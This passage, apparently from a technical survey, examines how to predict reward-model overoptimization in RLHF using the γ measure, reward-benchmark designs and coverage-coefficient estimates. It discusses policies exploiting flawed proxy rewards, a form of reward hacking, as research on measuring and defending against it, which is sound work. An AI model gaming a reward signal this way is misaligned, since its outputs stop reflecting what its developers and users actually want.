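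The degree of overoptimization, $\gamma$, predicted performance well, explaining more than 70% of the variation between PPO policies ($r^2 > 0.7$). It also closely matched best-of-64 results, but on the problems used to calculate $\gamma$ this is partly guaranteed, because best-of-64 is one point on the curve from which $\gamma$ is calculated. Its success with PPO and on a separate set of exam problems is more informative.

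Calculating $\gamma$ takes more than 500,000 scores per reward model, so Kim and colleagues looked for a test that gives similar results with less computation. They compared 16 designs, and the table shows how well some of them matched $\gamma$ for one of the two policies.

| Preferred responses | Rejected responses | Rule | $r^2$ with γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human solution | One from a GPT-4 model without RLHF | Compare the pair | 0.03 |
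| One GPT-4o solution | One from a random model | Compare the pair | 0.82 |
| Three styles of one GPT-4o solution | Three styles of one GPT-4o solution | Average over nine pairs | 0.41 |
| Three from random models | Three from random models | Average over nine pairs | 0.89 |
| Three from random models | Three from random models | Every preferred response must win | 0.94 |

RewardBench uses the design in the top row for mathematics. Human solutions averaged 219 tokens, while the rejected responses tended to be much longer, so a reward model could do well just by preferring short answers. Accuracy became a much better predictor when the test used responses from many models and made the correct and incorrect ones similar in style and length. This improvement is far larger than any Wen and colleagues or Shang and colleagues found by changing the formula.

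A closer match with $\gamma$ did not always mean a better prediction of PPO results. One benchmark design had an $r^2$ of about 0.9 for $\gamma$ but only 0.74 for PPO, while another had more than 0.83 for PPO. Kim and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law and advise against designing a benchmark only to match $\gamma$. They point out that best-of-N depends on exact ranking at the top, while PPO needs a steady learning signal. But because compute was limited, they ran PPO with only ten reward models for one policy and nine for the other, too few to distinguish reliably between 0.74 and 0.83.

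The design also worked outside mathematics. With nine reward models and best-of-16 sampling, it predicted code results better than RewardBench and RM-Bench did. On safety prompts, its Spearman correlation was above 0.6, but its $r^2$ was low.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) proposes comparing the whole distributions of proxy and true rewards during training, because their averages can hide differences among the highest-scoring responses. The comparison could reveal a long tail of inflated scores. However, distributions alone don't show which responses get the high scores. If the true rewards were symmetric around zero, a proxy that reversed every sign would have the same distribution but the opposite ranking.

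### Why coverage is hard to estimate

The coverage coefficient is hard to use as a predictor because it depends on the optimized policy, and a developer needs it before training, when that policy doesn't exist yet. It would otherwise seem a natural addition to these measures, since *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) describes a coefficient of this kind as an amplification factor for reward model error.

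For training with a KL penalty, the standard formula gives the ideal final policy. A developer can draw $n$ responses from the reference policy, give each a weight $w_i = e^{\hat r(x,y_i)/\lambda}$, and estimate the coverage coefficient as

$$\hat C = \frac{n\sum_i w_i^2}{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}$$

This estimate can't exceed $n$, so a sample of 100 responses can't reveal a coefficient of 1,000. For Model 1 with a penalty strength of 0.01, the true coefficient is about 980, but the 90% of such samples that don't include D give an estimate of about 5. The estimate is most misleading when the danger comes from a response the developer hasn't seen.

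Real training may also stop far from the ideal policy. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, predict the outcome of training on a new reward by combining policies already trained on other rewards. They add up the log density ratios of those policies, with weights fitted to a small set of responses scored by the new reward. This gives an approximate final policy without further training, and a developer could use it to estimate coverage. But if the new reward model has a flaw that none of the old rewards shared, the combined policy may not move toward it. (PoEM's own "coverage score" measures how well the fitted weights explain the new reward, which is a different quantity.)

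After training, a developer can calculate the density ratio of any response exactly. The average ratio, which is the coverage coefficient, is harder to estimate because whole-response ratios vary so much. If the logarithm of the ratio is normally distributed over the policy's responses, the coverage coefficient is $e^{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. At a KL divergence of 10, a typical response is about 22,000 times more likely under the trained policy than under the reference policy, but the average ratio is about 485 million. Half of that average comes from about one in 250,000 of the policy's responses, so a sample of a few thousand would almost always give far too low an estimate.

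The reference distribution may also be unknown. *Generalisation of RLHF* compares the policy with the distribution of the reward model's training data, which is the relevant comparison if the developer knows the error only on those data. But public preference datasets often combine responses from many models, and nobody can calculate how likely that mixture was to produce a new response.

The best policy is unknown, so the theory in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) replaces its distribution with one that can be computed from the available data. A coverage coefficient measures how much worse this substitute is. The coefficient is finite only if the data cover every feature the best policy uses. If they don't, no choice of which responses to label can supply the missing information.

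Knowing the coverage coefficient would not be enough to predict regret, because the errors can be too rare to show up in a labeled sample. If a developer labels $n$ responses and finds no serious overestimate, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. Ruling out an overrated response that the reference policy gives once in 100,000 draws would take about 300,000 labels on that policy's responses. Yet best-of-1,000 sampling would return that response about 1% of the time if the reward model always gave it the top score.
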